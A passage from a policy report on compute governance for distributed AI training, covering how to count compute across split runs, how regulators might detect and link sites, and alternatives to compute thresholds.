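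The attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning are a clearer case. Erben and colleagues would count a computation if it updates the model's parameters, or if it creates training material that depends on the model's current state. The attempts meet the second condition, whichever site generates them. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took only about 10^11, so counting only the updates would have missed more than 99% of the computation.

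They would also let developers leave minor operations out of their detailed records if those operations make up less than 20% of the total. In a split run, this allowance should apply to the run as a whole. If each site could claim it separately, six equal sites would each fall under 20%, and none would have to keep detailed records.

### Discarded work

The Commission, Erben and colleagues, and Aguirre all leave failed experiments out of the total, since these contribute nothing to the model except what people learned from them. This exclusion rarely matters when a site drops out of a run, because everything the site contributed to earlier merges still counts. If sites exchange updates every 1,000 seconds, it loses at most 17 minutes of work.

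Compute used for selection is harder to classify. The Commission counts samples that a developer generates and then rejects, but if a developer runs ten data-generation experiments and nine fail, it can leave out those nine. This distinction is hard to defend in principle, because in both cases the developer used compute on failures to find the successes. Aguirre excludes trial models that people discard "on the basis of human judgment". In the Teutonic competition, a fixed test decided which challengers would replace the current model, so the 1,960 that failed might count under his rule but not under the others.

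The bigger risk in practice is that a developer slightly over a limit may describe part of its work as an experiment so that it isn't counted. Counting every failed experiment would discourage research, including safety research, and make the total depend on the developer's luck. The regulator could instead require developers to list excluded work separately in their reports. This would make it easy to spot an "experiment" at another site that used as much computation as the main run.

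### Should a split run get a discount?

Splitting a run wastes some computation. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, separates the operations that the chips perform from the smaller number that would have produced an equally good model at one site. In simplified form:

single-site equivalent = operations performed × efficiency

A developer that expects a split run to be 80% efficient has to perform 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP to get the equivalent of 10^26 FLOP at one site. A raw count therefore puts a split run over the threshold sooner than an equally good run at a single site. The effect can be large in runs with many copies of the model. In Rahman's simulations, averaging the copies' updates wastes between 10% and 85% of the computation.

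The one exception is DiLoCo with two copies, which Charles and colleagues found had an advantage equivalent to about 4% more compute. That is well within the error of any estimate a regulator would receive.

A developer might ask for a discount, arguing that its split run produced a weaker model than the raw count suggests. The regulator should refuse, because the efficiency of a split run is an estimate that nobody can check without training the same model again at one site. With a discount, a developer that performed 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP could claim an efficiency of 80%, report 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP and fall below the limit.

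### A memory limit for clusters

Cluster thresholds need their own way of linking parts. The draft treaty's definition of a cluster already covers distant chips that work together. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the draft, now considers that definition hard to enforce, because the operator of one small group of chips could deny that the group was part of anything larger (*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, 2026).

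MIRI therefore proposes an amendment that would make it harder to keep a useful cluster unregistered. Operators would have to register any cluster that exceeded either the existing limit of 16 H100-equivalents or a new limit of 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB in total, at 80 GB each.

A site that trains its own copy has to store the whole model, along with several working values for each parameter. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a limit on computing capacity alone lets a small cluster hold a large model. Rahman estimates that the new limit would cut the largest model that fits in one unregistered cluster from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion, which implies about 14 bytes per parameter. To go further, a developer would have to spread each copy over several clusters or train a small model for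 much longer than is efficient, and both waste computation.

MIRI says the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many clusters. Rahman also estimates five times as many clusters, but puts the extra cost at about 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Both sets of estimates are rough because they depend on a simulator that Rahman fitted to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies. The number of clusters probably matters more than the cost, because each additional cluster means more purchases and more staff, and so more people who might report the operation.

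Rahman expects little burden on ordinary users. A workstation with four to eight chips and a standard server with 640 GB of memory would both be exempt. Film studios' rendering computers generally use a different kind of memory, which wouldn't count.

This may be too optimistic. A university department with 24 older A100 chips, at 80 GB each, has 1,920 GB of memory but only about as much computing capacity as eight H100s. It would be well under the present limit but over the new one of 1,280 GB. Newer chips also tend to have more memory, and nine chips with 144 GB each would exceed the new limit. A limit fixed in gigabytes will therefore cover ever smaller groups of chips unless somebody revises it. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the memory limit might be enough and that, if it isn't, governments could further lower the permitted size of unmonitored clusters. That would make tracking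 chips harder and more intrusive.

The amendment doesn't change anything for the four-country run, because each site is already far over the draft's computing limit. A memory limit helps against runs split into a great many very small pieces, but only if the agreement is strict enough to require registration of clusters that small.

### Should structuring be a separate offence?

An aggregation rule removes much of the reason for compute structuring. If all four sites count towards one total, a developer gains nothing by splitting the run and reporting it honestly. A separate offence would then only have to cover developers that hide the connection between the parts or exploit something the sum doesn't cover, such as a cluster threshold or an excluded stage of training.

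Hiding the connection is the easier of the two to prosecute, because the developer's reason for splitting the run is irrelevant. The prosecutor has to prove that the developer knew the four sites were training one model and reported them as something else. Contracts, work schedules and records of the merged updates could show this. The offence is then a false or missing report, which most regulatory laws already punish.

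Exploiting a gap, by contrast, differs from ordinary business only in its purpose. For example, the company from the first section, with 60,000 H100-equivalents and a cluster limit of 50,000, builds four sites with 15,000 each. Its files contain two genuine documents, a letter from a utility refusing to connect one large site and an email from a manager who is pleased that none of the four will need to register.

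The verdict would depend on how the law defined purpose. If evasion had to be the only purpose, the company would be acquitted, and so would almost everyone else, because there is nearly always some engineering reason to split a run. If it were enough for evasion to be one purpose among several, the company could be guilty because a manager had noticed the law. A better test is whether the company would have built four sites if there had been no limit. Dates and prices can help answer that. If the utility's refusal came before the email, that supports the company. If the company had turned down a cheaper single site with enough power, and gained nothing else from the split, the prosecutor would have a strong case.

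Even this test will often be inconclusive, so it makes sense to reserve it for criminal penalties. For registration and reporting, the law could presume that sites under common control form one cluster if they train the same model, and let the operator try to show otherwise. A company that was unsure could describe its plans to the regulator before building and ask for a binding answer.

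## How could a regulator find out that the parts belong together?

If a developer reports the whole run honestly, the regulator only has to check the figures. Otherwise, the regulator's chance of finding out depends mostly on who owns the chips. A cloud company keeps records of who rents its chips and roughly what they are doing, so it can add up a customer's jobs. Nobody keeps such records for privately owned chips, so the regulator has to look at purchases, staff and buildings instead. In both cases, the regulator has to establish that a site is training a model and that other sites are training the same one. Most published methods help only with the first.

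### Adding up a customer's jobs

For rented chips, Seferis and Fist set out in detail how the cloud-customer rule from the previous section could work. Their procedure rests on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud companies can host a frontier training run.
2. These companies record basic facts about every job, such as the number and type of chips, the running time, the speed of the links between machines, and the amount of data going in and out. They don't see the customer's code or data.
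3. They know who their customers are.
4. They report large jobs to each other or to a central body.
5. Developers want to finish training a new model within about 18 months.

Cloud companies already collect most of these records and check their customers' identities, but they mostly don't report large jobs to anyone else yet.

The company first gives each job one of three labels. A job that the customer declares as training is "training". For any other job, the company compares the total number of operations, the operations per second, and the link speed with set limits. A job over all three limits is "training", a job over one or two is "potentially training", and a job under all three is "non-training". Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a job wouldn't help much, because a customer can add fake activity but can't remove the operations that training needs.

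The company or central body then adds up the compute of one customer's possible training jobs. It always includes jobs that ran one after another, but includes jobs that ran at the same time only if they exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the total is over the legal limit, or the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within about three years, an inspector examines the jobs more closely.

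Reaching a limit of 10^26 FLOP in three years takes about 10^18 operations a second. Each site in the four-country run performs nearly six times that, so the speed test would flag each one on its own. This matters if four partners each rent one site under their own name. The procedure adds up jobs by customer, so it would never combine theirs, but the speed test would still lead to a visit to each partner.

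The data limit is harder to set. Seferis and Fist suggest multiplying the model's size by the expected number of updates, then lowering the result by a "few orders of magnitude" for safety. In the four-country run, a site sending full 16-bit gradients at every step would send about a million terabytes in 100 days, but only about 2,500 if it sent 4-bit gradients every 100 steps. A regulator who lowered the limit a hundredfold, to 10,000 terabytes, would therefore fail to link the four sites, but lowering it a thousandfold, to 1,000, would be enough.

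The procedure would also raise many false alarms. Almost any job on a modern AI cluster has fast links, so much ordinary work would count as "potentially training". The speed test would flag any customer that ran such jobs on about 2,600 H100s, even for a day. Seferis and Fist accept this because few customers can afford frontier-scale computing and an unnecessary inspection does less harm than a missed run.

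Seferis and Fist work through hypothetical cases and have not tested the method on real cloud jobs. They say the public data sets of such jobs don't represent frontier training.

The paper acknowledges that detection could fail with the late merging described earlier, where the sites exchange almost no data. Detection would be even harder if the separately trained parts could also be small, and the paper suggests regulators might then need checks built into the chips. It cited as reassurance that researchers had so far tried low-communication training only on models of up to about a billion parameters. Covenant-72B, trained since then, is about 72 times that size, but its sites still exchanged updates regularly, so it isn't an example of the failure case.

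### Recognising training

The method depends on cloud companies being able to tell training from other work. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* pointed out that nobody had systematically tested whether they can do this when customers disguise their jobs. Two months later, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reported such a test.

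Researchers recorded 1,404 runs of training, ordinary model use and unrelated computing on nine kinds of Nvidia chip. Once a second, software read measurements such as power draw, temperature and memory use, which reveal nothing about the model's contents. A classifier trained on these readings was right 98.2% of the time. It mislabelled about 3% of the samples of other work as training, so a regulator would want to judge a job on more than one short sample.

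Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to recognise them. In the hardest round, they used inside knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier to design the disguises. The new version recognised 43% to 87% of the disguised jobs when it had not seen that kind of disguise before, and all of them when it had. Training spread over several chips was much easier to spot, at 99.6% or better. This is encouraging for large runs, but the biggest machine in the tests had eight chips.

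Energy use helps the inspector because training takes about three times as much computation per token as only using the model. A developer trying to disguise training can move the energy use around or slow the training down, but can't avoid the extra computation or the energy it takes.

A cloud company can trust these readings because it controls the machines, but a company that owns its chips could send the regulator false ones. Rahman and Tajdari say that such chips would need secure monitoring software and tamper-resistant readings, signed with a key held in the hardware.

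A regulator could also measure a facility's power use with a meter the owner doesn't control. Training repeats the same cycle, and power use rises and falls with it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this pattern in simulated data. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Against the most effective of eight disguises, it detected at least 87% of runs over a full day. In small-scale training, that disguise also required roughly two to four times as much compute to reach the same result.

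The regulator can install a meter only in a building it knows about. Even then, meters in four countries could show that all four sites were training without showing that they were training one model.

### Chips that nobody rents out

Large private sites are fairly easy to find. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* says satellites can readily detect facilities above about 10 megawatts. Each site in the four-country run would use about 24 megawatts with H100s, based on that paper's figures for power and cooling. Newer chips might reduce that to around 10 megawatts.

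Small sites are the harder problem. Rahman's modelling suggests that developers could, at extra cost, assemble runs above current thresholds from clusters too small to require registration. The modelling extrapolates beyond published experiments, to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that proposals for international agreements focus more on keeping known computing capacity under official control than on detecting capacity outside it.

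Rahman also rates the possible countermeasures. The ratings are judgements, with no measured detection rates behind them:

| Measure | What it observes | What must exist first | Against non-state actors | Against states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | Who has each chip, and where | A duty to report, and chips that can answer | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower rewards | What staff and contractors know | Legal protection, money and somewhere to report | High | Low |
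| Challenge inspections | What is inside a building | A right to enter at short notice | Medium | Medium |
| Procurement records | Purchases of chips, equipment and buildings | Sellers' records and a power to audit | Not rated separately | Not rated separately |
| Traffic monitoring | The volume and route of encrypted data | Access to internet providers' records | Very low | Very low |

A chip registry records who owns each chip and every sale, move and disposal. It works against split runs because they need at least as many chips as a run at one site, and usually more. But the registry would have to be nearly complete, because the four-country run needs only 58,000 H100s, less than 0.4% of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted in late 2025. A registry that covered 99% of those chips would still miss enough for two such runs. MIRI expects that finding and tracking a very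 large share of existing chips would leave little room for secret ones. That seems too confident unless the share is well above 99%.

A location check confirms where a chip is without a visit. A server at a known place sends the chip a request, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 km away, and in practice it is nearer because light is slower in fibre. Using several servers can narrow down the area. But if someone extracted the key, the replies would no longer prove where the chip is, so according to Scher and Thiergart, these checks need better protection against tampering than chips now have. They also describe a low-tech alternative that could start immediately, in which inspectors count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make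 sure none are removed.

Engineers have already demonstrated location checks on H100s, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026). The Chip Security Act, a US bill against smuggling, could make these checks more common. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, that the company could implement the bill's measures. The chip industry's trade association had called the measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

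*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that Congress was still negotiating the Act in November as part of the annual defence bill. The version that a House committee passed in March applies to chips that are exported or already abroad, so it would do little to help a regulator find sites inside the United States. It would also let the Commerce Department choose audits instead of location checks. According to the paper, owners can't add location checks to chips already in use that lack the right firmware, so these chips would stay outside the system until they wore out or became obsolete.

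### People, purchases and visits

Every additional site needs a building, a power connection, deliveries and repairs, so more people know something about it. Rahman therefore thinks whistleblower programmes would work well against private groups. These would be modelled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to create a similar programme for reporting illegal chip exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). The bill, which then went to the House, doesn't cover unauthorised training, but Rahman suggests a parallel programme that would.

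Many of these people would know only part of the operation. The paper on power monitoring estimates that one or two technicians could maintain more than a hundred small sites, although electricians, internet installers and building owners might also notice something unusual. An electrician who has seen one room full of chips can't tell from that alone that it is part of a training run in four countries. The office receiving the reports should therefore accept incomplete ones and compare them. The people who schedule the work and merge the updates know far more, and a reward would have to be large enough to interest them.

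Rahman rates whistleblower programmes low against a state because a foreign reward office can't easily reach or protect the state's employees. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. But whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work need relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the methods based on chips and sensors until much more research is done. A regulator that had to start next year would therefore have to rely mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work.

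A regulator can find evidence in purchases even when nobody talks. By the earlier estimate, the four-country run needs about $600 million worth of chips, as well as transformers, cooling equipment and network links. Rahman thinks that private buying on this scale is easy to detect in a market economy, and compares detecting it to the audits that uncover split-up cash deposits. The regulator needs records from chip sellers and resellers, and someone has to match orders placed by different companies. The regulator would probably learn less about a state that bought through its own agencies or made its own chips.

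The draft treaty would authorise challenge inspections, which are visits at short notice to places that inspectors suspect. Rahman cites as a precedent the agreement between the United States and Russia to allow up to 18 inspections a year at each other's nuclear sites from 2011. Rehman criticises the Chip Security Act for providing only for "periodic" audits, because an owner who knows the date can move the evidence.

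Inspectors with access to the sites can compare the models saved there. In an ordinary DiLoCo run, all the sites hold identical copies of the model at the start of each round. If two sites have saved the same parameters, they are almost certainly part of one run, since independently trained models would differ. To check this without taking the parameters away, inspectors could have each site compute a hash, a short code that changes completely if any parameter changes, and compare the codes. This wouldn't work if the sites never held exactly the same version at the same time, as can happen with Decoupled DiLoCo, or if each site held different layers of the model. Inspectors would then have to rely on network logs and work schedules.

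Rahman adds that inspectors should visit suspected sites at the same time. Closing one may not stop the run, and it warns everyone else.

Random visits can help too, and they work better when there are more sites to find. If k of N possible buildings hide a site and inspectors visit n of them,

chance of finding at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − k/N)^n

The power-monitoring paper estimates that about 235,000 buildings and other premises in the United States use enough electricity to conceal a small site. If 130 of them concealed one, about 2,700 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one within two years. If only 13 did, the same chance would require about 24,000 inspections a year. For comparison, the US workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

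These estimates assume that inspectors recognise every site they visit. If half went unnoticed, the number of visits would have to double. The estimates also assume that inspectors have electricity data they can trust, which they might not get from a foreign government.

Utilities have found hidden operations of about this size before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s. BC Hydro compared the electricity it sent down each line with the amounts on customers' meters, and cut the theft by more than 80%. That comparison wouldn't reveal an AI site that pays for its electricity, but the site would still stand out from most businesses because it would use nearly as much power at night as during the day.

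How high the chance of detection needs to be depends on the penalty. According to the power-monitoring paper, a rational developer evades the law only if

chance of being caught < gain / (gain + penalty)

If a developer expects to gain $100 million from an unreported run and the penalty is $1 million, the maximum under California's SB 53, the regulator would have to catch 99% of such runs to deter the developer. With a penalty of $100 million, catching half would be enough. No detection method in this section has been shown to catch close to 99% of runs, so raising the penalty would probably cost less than improving detection.

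### Does internet traffic give a run away?

Seferis and Fist think that data exchanges make split runs detectable, while Rahman gives traffic monitoring the lowest rating in the table. They are writing about different hardware, so their views don't necessarily conflict.

Seferis and Fist assume that the chips are rented from cloud companies. A cloud company knows that a job is using thousands of AI chips, who pays for it, and how much data leaves it. It can ask why a training job is exchanging terabytes with a job at another cloud company. Rahman assumes that the chips are at small private sites with ordinary internet connections. The internet provider sees a customer sending a moderate amount of encrypted data, and may not know that the building contains any AI chips. The volume and route of the data don't show what they are for. Rahman says more research is needed, but thinks the evader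 seems to have the advantage.

An experiment in July 2026 shows how much the position of the monitor matters. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, put software monitors on two connected machines with two chips each. The machines exchanged about 10 kilobytes a second when answering users' text requests and about 2 gigabytes a second during ordinary training. Switching to DiLoCo, with an exchange every 500 steps, cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the exchanges still produced bursts of up to 200 megabytes a second, which set off the alarm.

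This supports Seferis and Fist, as long as someone can measure the traffic where the chips are. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that the owner of the machines could easily falsify their monitor's readings. Their trial was very small, with only four chips, and didn't test reinforcement learning. Loading a model onto the machines also exceeded their limit, so even honest users would need an exception.

For the four-country run, traffic records would be useful if the organiser rented the sites. If it owned them, traffic of several gigabits a second from a large data centre would prove little, because customers' requests and backups can produce as much.

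### Sharing information across borders

Suppose the organiser rents each of the four sites from a different cloud company, and each company reports to its own government. Each site performs 5 × 10^23 FLOP a day, so it reaches the proposed reporting level of 10^24 FLOP after two days. The whole run passes 10^26 FLOP on day 50, so the four governments have about seven weeks to discover that their reports concern one run.

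The quarterly reports that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 could arrive too late. Even weekly exchanges of information would be too slow for the EU's limit of 10^25, because the run passes it on day five. It would be better to exchange information when the customer books the chips, since cloud companies need to know the size and length of a large job in advance.

The governments also need a way to recognise the customer. Seferis and Fist suggest using customer codes instead of legal names. The codes help only if every country uses the same ones and can trace subsidiaries to their parent. Otherwise four subsidiaries would appear as four customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes identity checks that cover a company's beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), its key staff and the purpose of the job. It also mentions a proposal for cloud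 companies to track a customer's chip-hours and give warnings at set fractions of a threshold, without seeing the customer's data or code.

Along with the code, each report would need the start and end dates, the number of operations, the speed, and the amount of data exchanged with other sites. Seferis and Fist expect the main obstacle to be political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a common procedure and a body to run it. They think cloud companies might start exchanging this information voluntarily. But the companies compete with each other, so it would be safer for a regulator to hold it.

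If one country doesn't take part, the others can still find some evidence that the sites are connected. A cloud company in a participating country would notice that a training job was regularly exchanging data with an address abroad, and could require the customer to explain it. The regulator would know that its compute total was incomplete, though not how much compute the foreign site was using.

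For privately owned chips, governments need to exchange records of serial numbers instead. If one country's registry shows that 5,000 chips were shipped to a second country, and the second country's registry never records their arrival, both governments have reason to investigate. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent research recommends tracking chips and making it easier for the United States and China to share information now, before either needs it to enforce an agreement.

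Companies will reasonably worry about their secrets. A competitor who saw that customer 417 had booked 14,500 chips for 100 days could estimate how large that customer's next model will be and when it will be ready. Replacing the customer's name with a code wouldn't hide it for long, because so few companies place orders this large. Governments could reduce the risk by first exchanging only codes and totals, then requesting details if the codes matched and the total was near a threshold.

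Inspections carry a greater risk, because the inspectors may work for a rival state and the model's parameters are the most valuable thing in the building. Baker and colleagues want both sides to examine the monitoring devices before using them, and the analysis not to expose models, data or code. One paper in MIRI's summary proposes a device that records everything entering or leaving a data centre and gives the inspectors only hashes. The inspectors could later ask the owner to send the same inputs again and check that the hashes matched. That would make it harder to run undeclared work in a known building, but the owner has to let someone install the device first.

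## Should regulation still rest on compute thresholds?

Compute thresholds are still a good way to find models that need a closer look, but a law that relied on them alone would now miss some of the strongest models. Critics object that a developer can split a run to stay below the limit, and that compute is a worse guide than it used to be to what a model can do. They often conflate these two objections. Adding up the compute used in every part of a run answers the first, at least in theory. It doesn't answer the second, because a developer that trains a strong model with little compute can stay below the limit without splitting the run.

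### Ball's argument

Dean Ball, a policy writer, argued in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (Hyperdimensional, autumn 2024) that splitting a training run across sites defeats compute thresholds. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists him as now working at OpenAI. Ball uses "decentralized training" for any run that spans several data centres, so his argument also covers distributed training.

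Ball's main example is the identity check. Proposals at the time would have made data centres verify only customers who rented enough computing to train a very large model. Ball objected that anyone who wanted to avoid the check could use the limit to work out how small to make each piece of a training run, and that three or four pieces might be enough. He didn't expect OpenAI or its main rivals to try this, but he worried that others might.

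The ability to split a training run across sites is a strong objection to rules that apply to each facility or booking separately, but a much weaker one to a limit on the model's total compute, since splitting the run doesn't lower the total.

Ball admitted that a lot was unknown, including whether one training run could use data centres with different owners or different kinds of chip. The Covenant-72B training run has since used data centres with different owners on a small scale, and Google has trained models on chips of different speeds, so the technical side of his argument is stronger now than when he made it.

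Most of Ball's case against thresholds, however, would apply even if developers trained every model at a single site. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed limit covers more small companies every year and legislators have to raise it. But developers also learn to get more out of the same compute, so a raised limit misses capable models. Ball pointed out that 18 months after GPT-4 came out, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks. He put GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters. He also thought that OpenAI's o1 models, which do better when they compute for longer before answering, would have escaped California's SB 1047.

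### Few owners, many chips

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, from 2025, reports a reply by Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research compute governance. They said only around a dozen companies owned enough data-centre capacity for a frontier run, even with all their sites combined. A government could track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud companies already know who rents large amounts of computing, and they could share that information to spot a customer who had split a job among them.

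Part of this reply is out of date. Another argument in the article is that small secret sites would need huge fibre connections, and that people would notice the construction work. That applies to a run that exchanges full gradients at every step, but the four-country run can work with a few gigabits a second.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing. This is consistent with the short list of owners in Heim and Pilz, because a cloud company can own chips that thousands of customers use. A regulator who watched only the leading developers would therefore probably overlook most of the world's capacity.

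Kryś and colleagues argue that low-communication training changes where developers can use chips, but doesn't reduce the number they need. Big companies can also adopt any method a start-up invents, so they should stay ahead. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls on chips to remain effective, and suggest that the controls could also cover memory speed and the networking equipment inside each machine. Very fast memory alone can be nearly half the cost of a top chip.

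Both replies hold only if dangerous models need a great many chips. If that number falls, there are more possible owners and the sites are easier to hide.

### Strong models below the limit

That number does seem to be falling. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. In his December statement, Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms and said that outsiders had typically overestimated how much compute Anthropic's models used. backslashN also quotes a remark that many of the models used "considerably less".

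If a frontier model's total training compute is below the threshold, adding up the compute used at every site won't catch it, and an inspector who found every chip would only confirm that it was under the threshold. But Kaplan's statement is about 10^26 FLOP, and doesn't show that these models would stay under a lower threshold. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, for example, would be at nine times the EU's threshold.

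Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many different tests on a single scale so that they could compare models over time. They estimated that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same capability. If that rate continued, a developer who wanted a model as good as the one from the four-country run could simply wait. The table compares waiting with splitting the run today, assuming a rule that counts each site separately:

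| Limit | Equal parts needed today | Wait until one undivided run is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 3 | About 5 months |
| 10^25 FLOP | 21 | About 20 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | 201 | About 3 years |

Waiting until training needs fewer chips is legal and requires no foreign sites. It also weakens the argument that few companies own enough chips. The four-country run needs 58,000 H100s for 100 days. If that number falls sixfold a year, about 1,600 would be enough after two years, and far more than a dozen companies have that many. The sixfold figure is a past average, though, and progress could slow.

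backslashN calls Kaplan's figures "really bad news" for international agreements that verify compute. One such plan would let developers publish better training methods, on the theory that only monitored clusters were big enough to use them. A commenter replies that it depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need, and guesses that Anthropic's strongest released models would still take about 10^26 FLOP even with the latest methods. Another thinks the news makes covert projects easier than the plan assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

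The commenters are guessing about models whose compute is secret. But the pessimists have a good case against any limit that stays fixed for years, because a fixed amount of compute doesn't correspond to a fixed level of danger. At any given time, though, more compute still produces a better model, and Kaplan himself calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### The case for decentralised training

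Some people don't want governments to regulate decentralised training too tightly, because they see it as a check on the power of a few companies. Kryś and colleagues set out this argument sympathetically. If capable models come only from a handful of firms, everyone else depends on those firms' decisions, and cheap, collectively owned models would give them an alternative. Decentralised training could also use private data, such as car sensor records, without the owners handing it over. Countries could contribute data to a shared model while keeping it at home.

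According to the same paper, a network with no central point of control may leave nobody able to stop a dangerous training run or answer for it. Kryś and colleagues don't take a side on whether decentralised AI is good overall. They suggest that governments may not need to intervene if it stays far behind the frontier and society can build adequate defences.

Investors are less cautious. *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Brukhman, 2026) describes decentralised networks as a third competitor to the United States and China that is closing the gap faster than either. Brukhman runs CoinFund, a venture firm that invests in blockchain companies, and stands to gain if people believe this. *Our Investment in Pluralis* (Brukhman, Braathen and Sharma) announces CoinFund's stake in Pluralis Research, a start-up trying to build such a network. Brukhman told Fortune (2025), which covered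 the investment, that success would "change the world". Kryś and colleagues counted about $145 million of venture capital in such start-ups by mid-2025.

The public record doesn't support the claim about closing the gap with frontier runs. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4, and between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, the compute used in internet-based runs grew no faster than that used in frontier runs. Brukhman also argues, according to Live Bitcoin News, that the world has enough ordinary chips for frontier training and that what's missing is better algorithms. Epoch AI's study concluded nearly the opposite, that getting enough chips was the harder problem. Since 2024, the makers of these networks have shown a lot of progress on algorithms but much less on obtaining hardware.

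Brukhman has a commercial interest, but the worry about concentrated power may still be right. Large developers have an interest too, since heavy rules on training may burden their smaller rivals more. But open models can also be trained without decentralised training (Marin's run uses donated capacity), and power can be concentrated within a network, as Covenant AI's founder complained about Bittensor. The worry is still a reason not to treat every split run as suspect, and not to set limits so low that they would ban the next model like Covenant-72B outright.

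### What could replace the compute trigger?

There are three main alternatives to relying on a high compute threshold. Each makes it less useful to spread a run over several countries, but opens a different gap:

| What triggers the duties | Does splitting across countries help an evader? | New gap |
|---|---|---|
| The size of the company | No, if the law counts its affiliates | New companies, small partners, governments and volunteer networks |
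| Tested capabilities | Hardly, because testers examine the finished model | Tests come late, and someone has to submit the model |
| A much lower compute limit | Only with a great many parts | Many more models to supervise, and the limit still wears out |

### Duties tied to the company

Ball argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that "the model" is a poor unit for regulation. Developers now do much of the important work after pretraining and may soon update a model continuously, so it never has a finished version. Regulating the company instead (entity-based regulation) avoids having to decide where one model ends and the next begins.

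Basing a company's duties on its revenue or spending also removes the accounting problems of a split run. The duties are the same whether the company trained its model in one country or four, and whether it merged the copies every 17 minutes or once at the end.

Anthropic (2026) proposes a mixture in its *Advanced AI Framework*, written mainly for the US federal government. A developer would be covered if it trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Different organisers of the same four-country run would get different answers:

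| Organiser | 2 × 10^26 FLOP is over the compute limit | Over either money limit? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with $2 billion of AI revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New company with no revenue that spends $700 million | Yes | No | No |
| Four partners with $400 million of AI revenue each | Yes | Only if the law adds them together | Unclear |
| Volunteer network with little income | Yes | No | No |

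The second row is the most worrying because a well-funded newcomer could train the model and stay under both money limits. By the earlier estimate, chips for this run would cost about $600 million. Splitting the run among separate organisations might still help developers avoid the limits, although splitting it among countries would not. Drafters can narrow that gap by treating organisations that train a model together as one developer, as New York does. The volunteer network is harder to cover, because there may be no company whose revenue or spending officials could measure.

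Company tests can also be too broad. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that they may cover huge firms in other industries that are only trying out AI. Anthropic's test reduces this problem by counting only AI revenue and AI research, but accountants must then decide how much of a search engine's income, for example, comes from AI.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) goes further and proposes that each company log all of its computing in chip-hours and label what each job was for. In its example disclosure, 66% of a company's compute goes to research that makes models more capable, and that share would fall to 20% under a slowdown. Sites in different countries would be separate entries in the same log.

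Dean and Larsen warn that a company under pressure could cheat the basic version. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a developer with a million H100-equivalents could have 60,000 of them unaccounted for, slightly more than the whole four-country run needs. Logs also don't cover chips that the company never declared.

### Duties triggered by tested capabilities

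A law could instead impose duties when tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon. Splitting the training across sites would do little to help a developer avoid those duties, because testers examine the finished model and don't need to know how many operations went into it.

Splitting a run makes this kind of regulation easier in one way. Every site in an ordinary DiLoCo run holds the complete model, so any one of the four countries could order its local operator to submit the model for testing, without help from the other three and without knowing the total compute. This wouldn't work with Pluralis's method, which gives each site only some of the layers.

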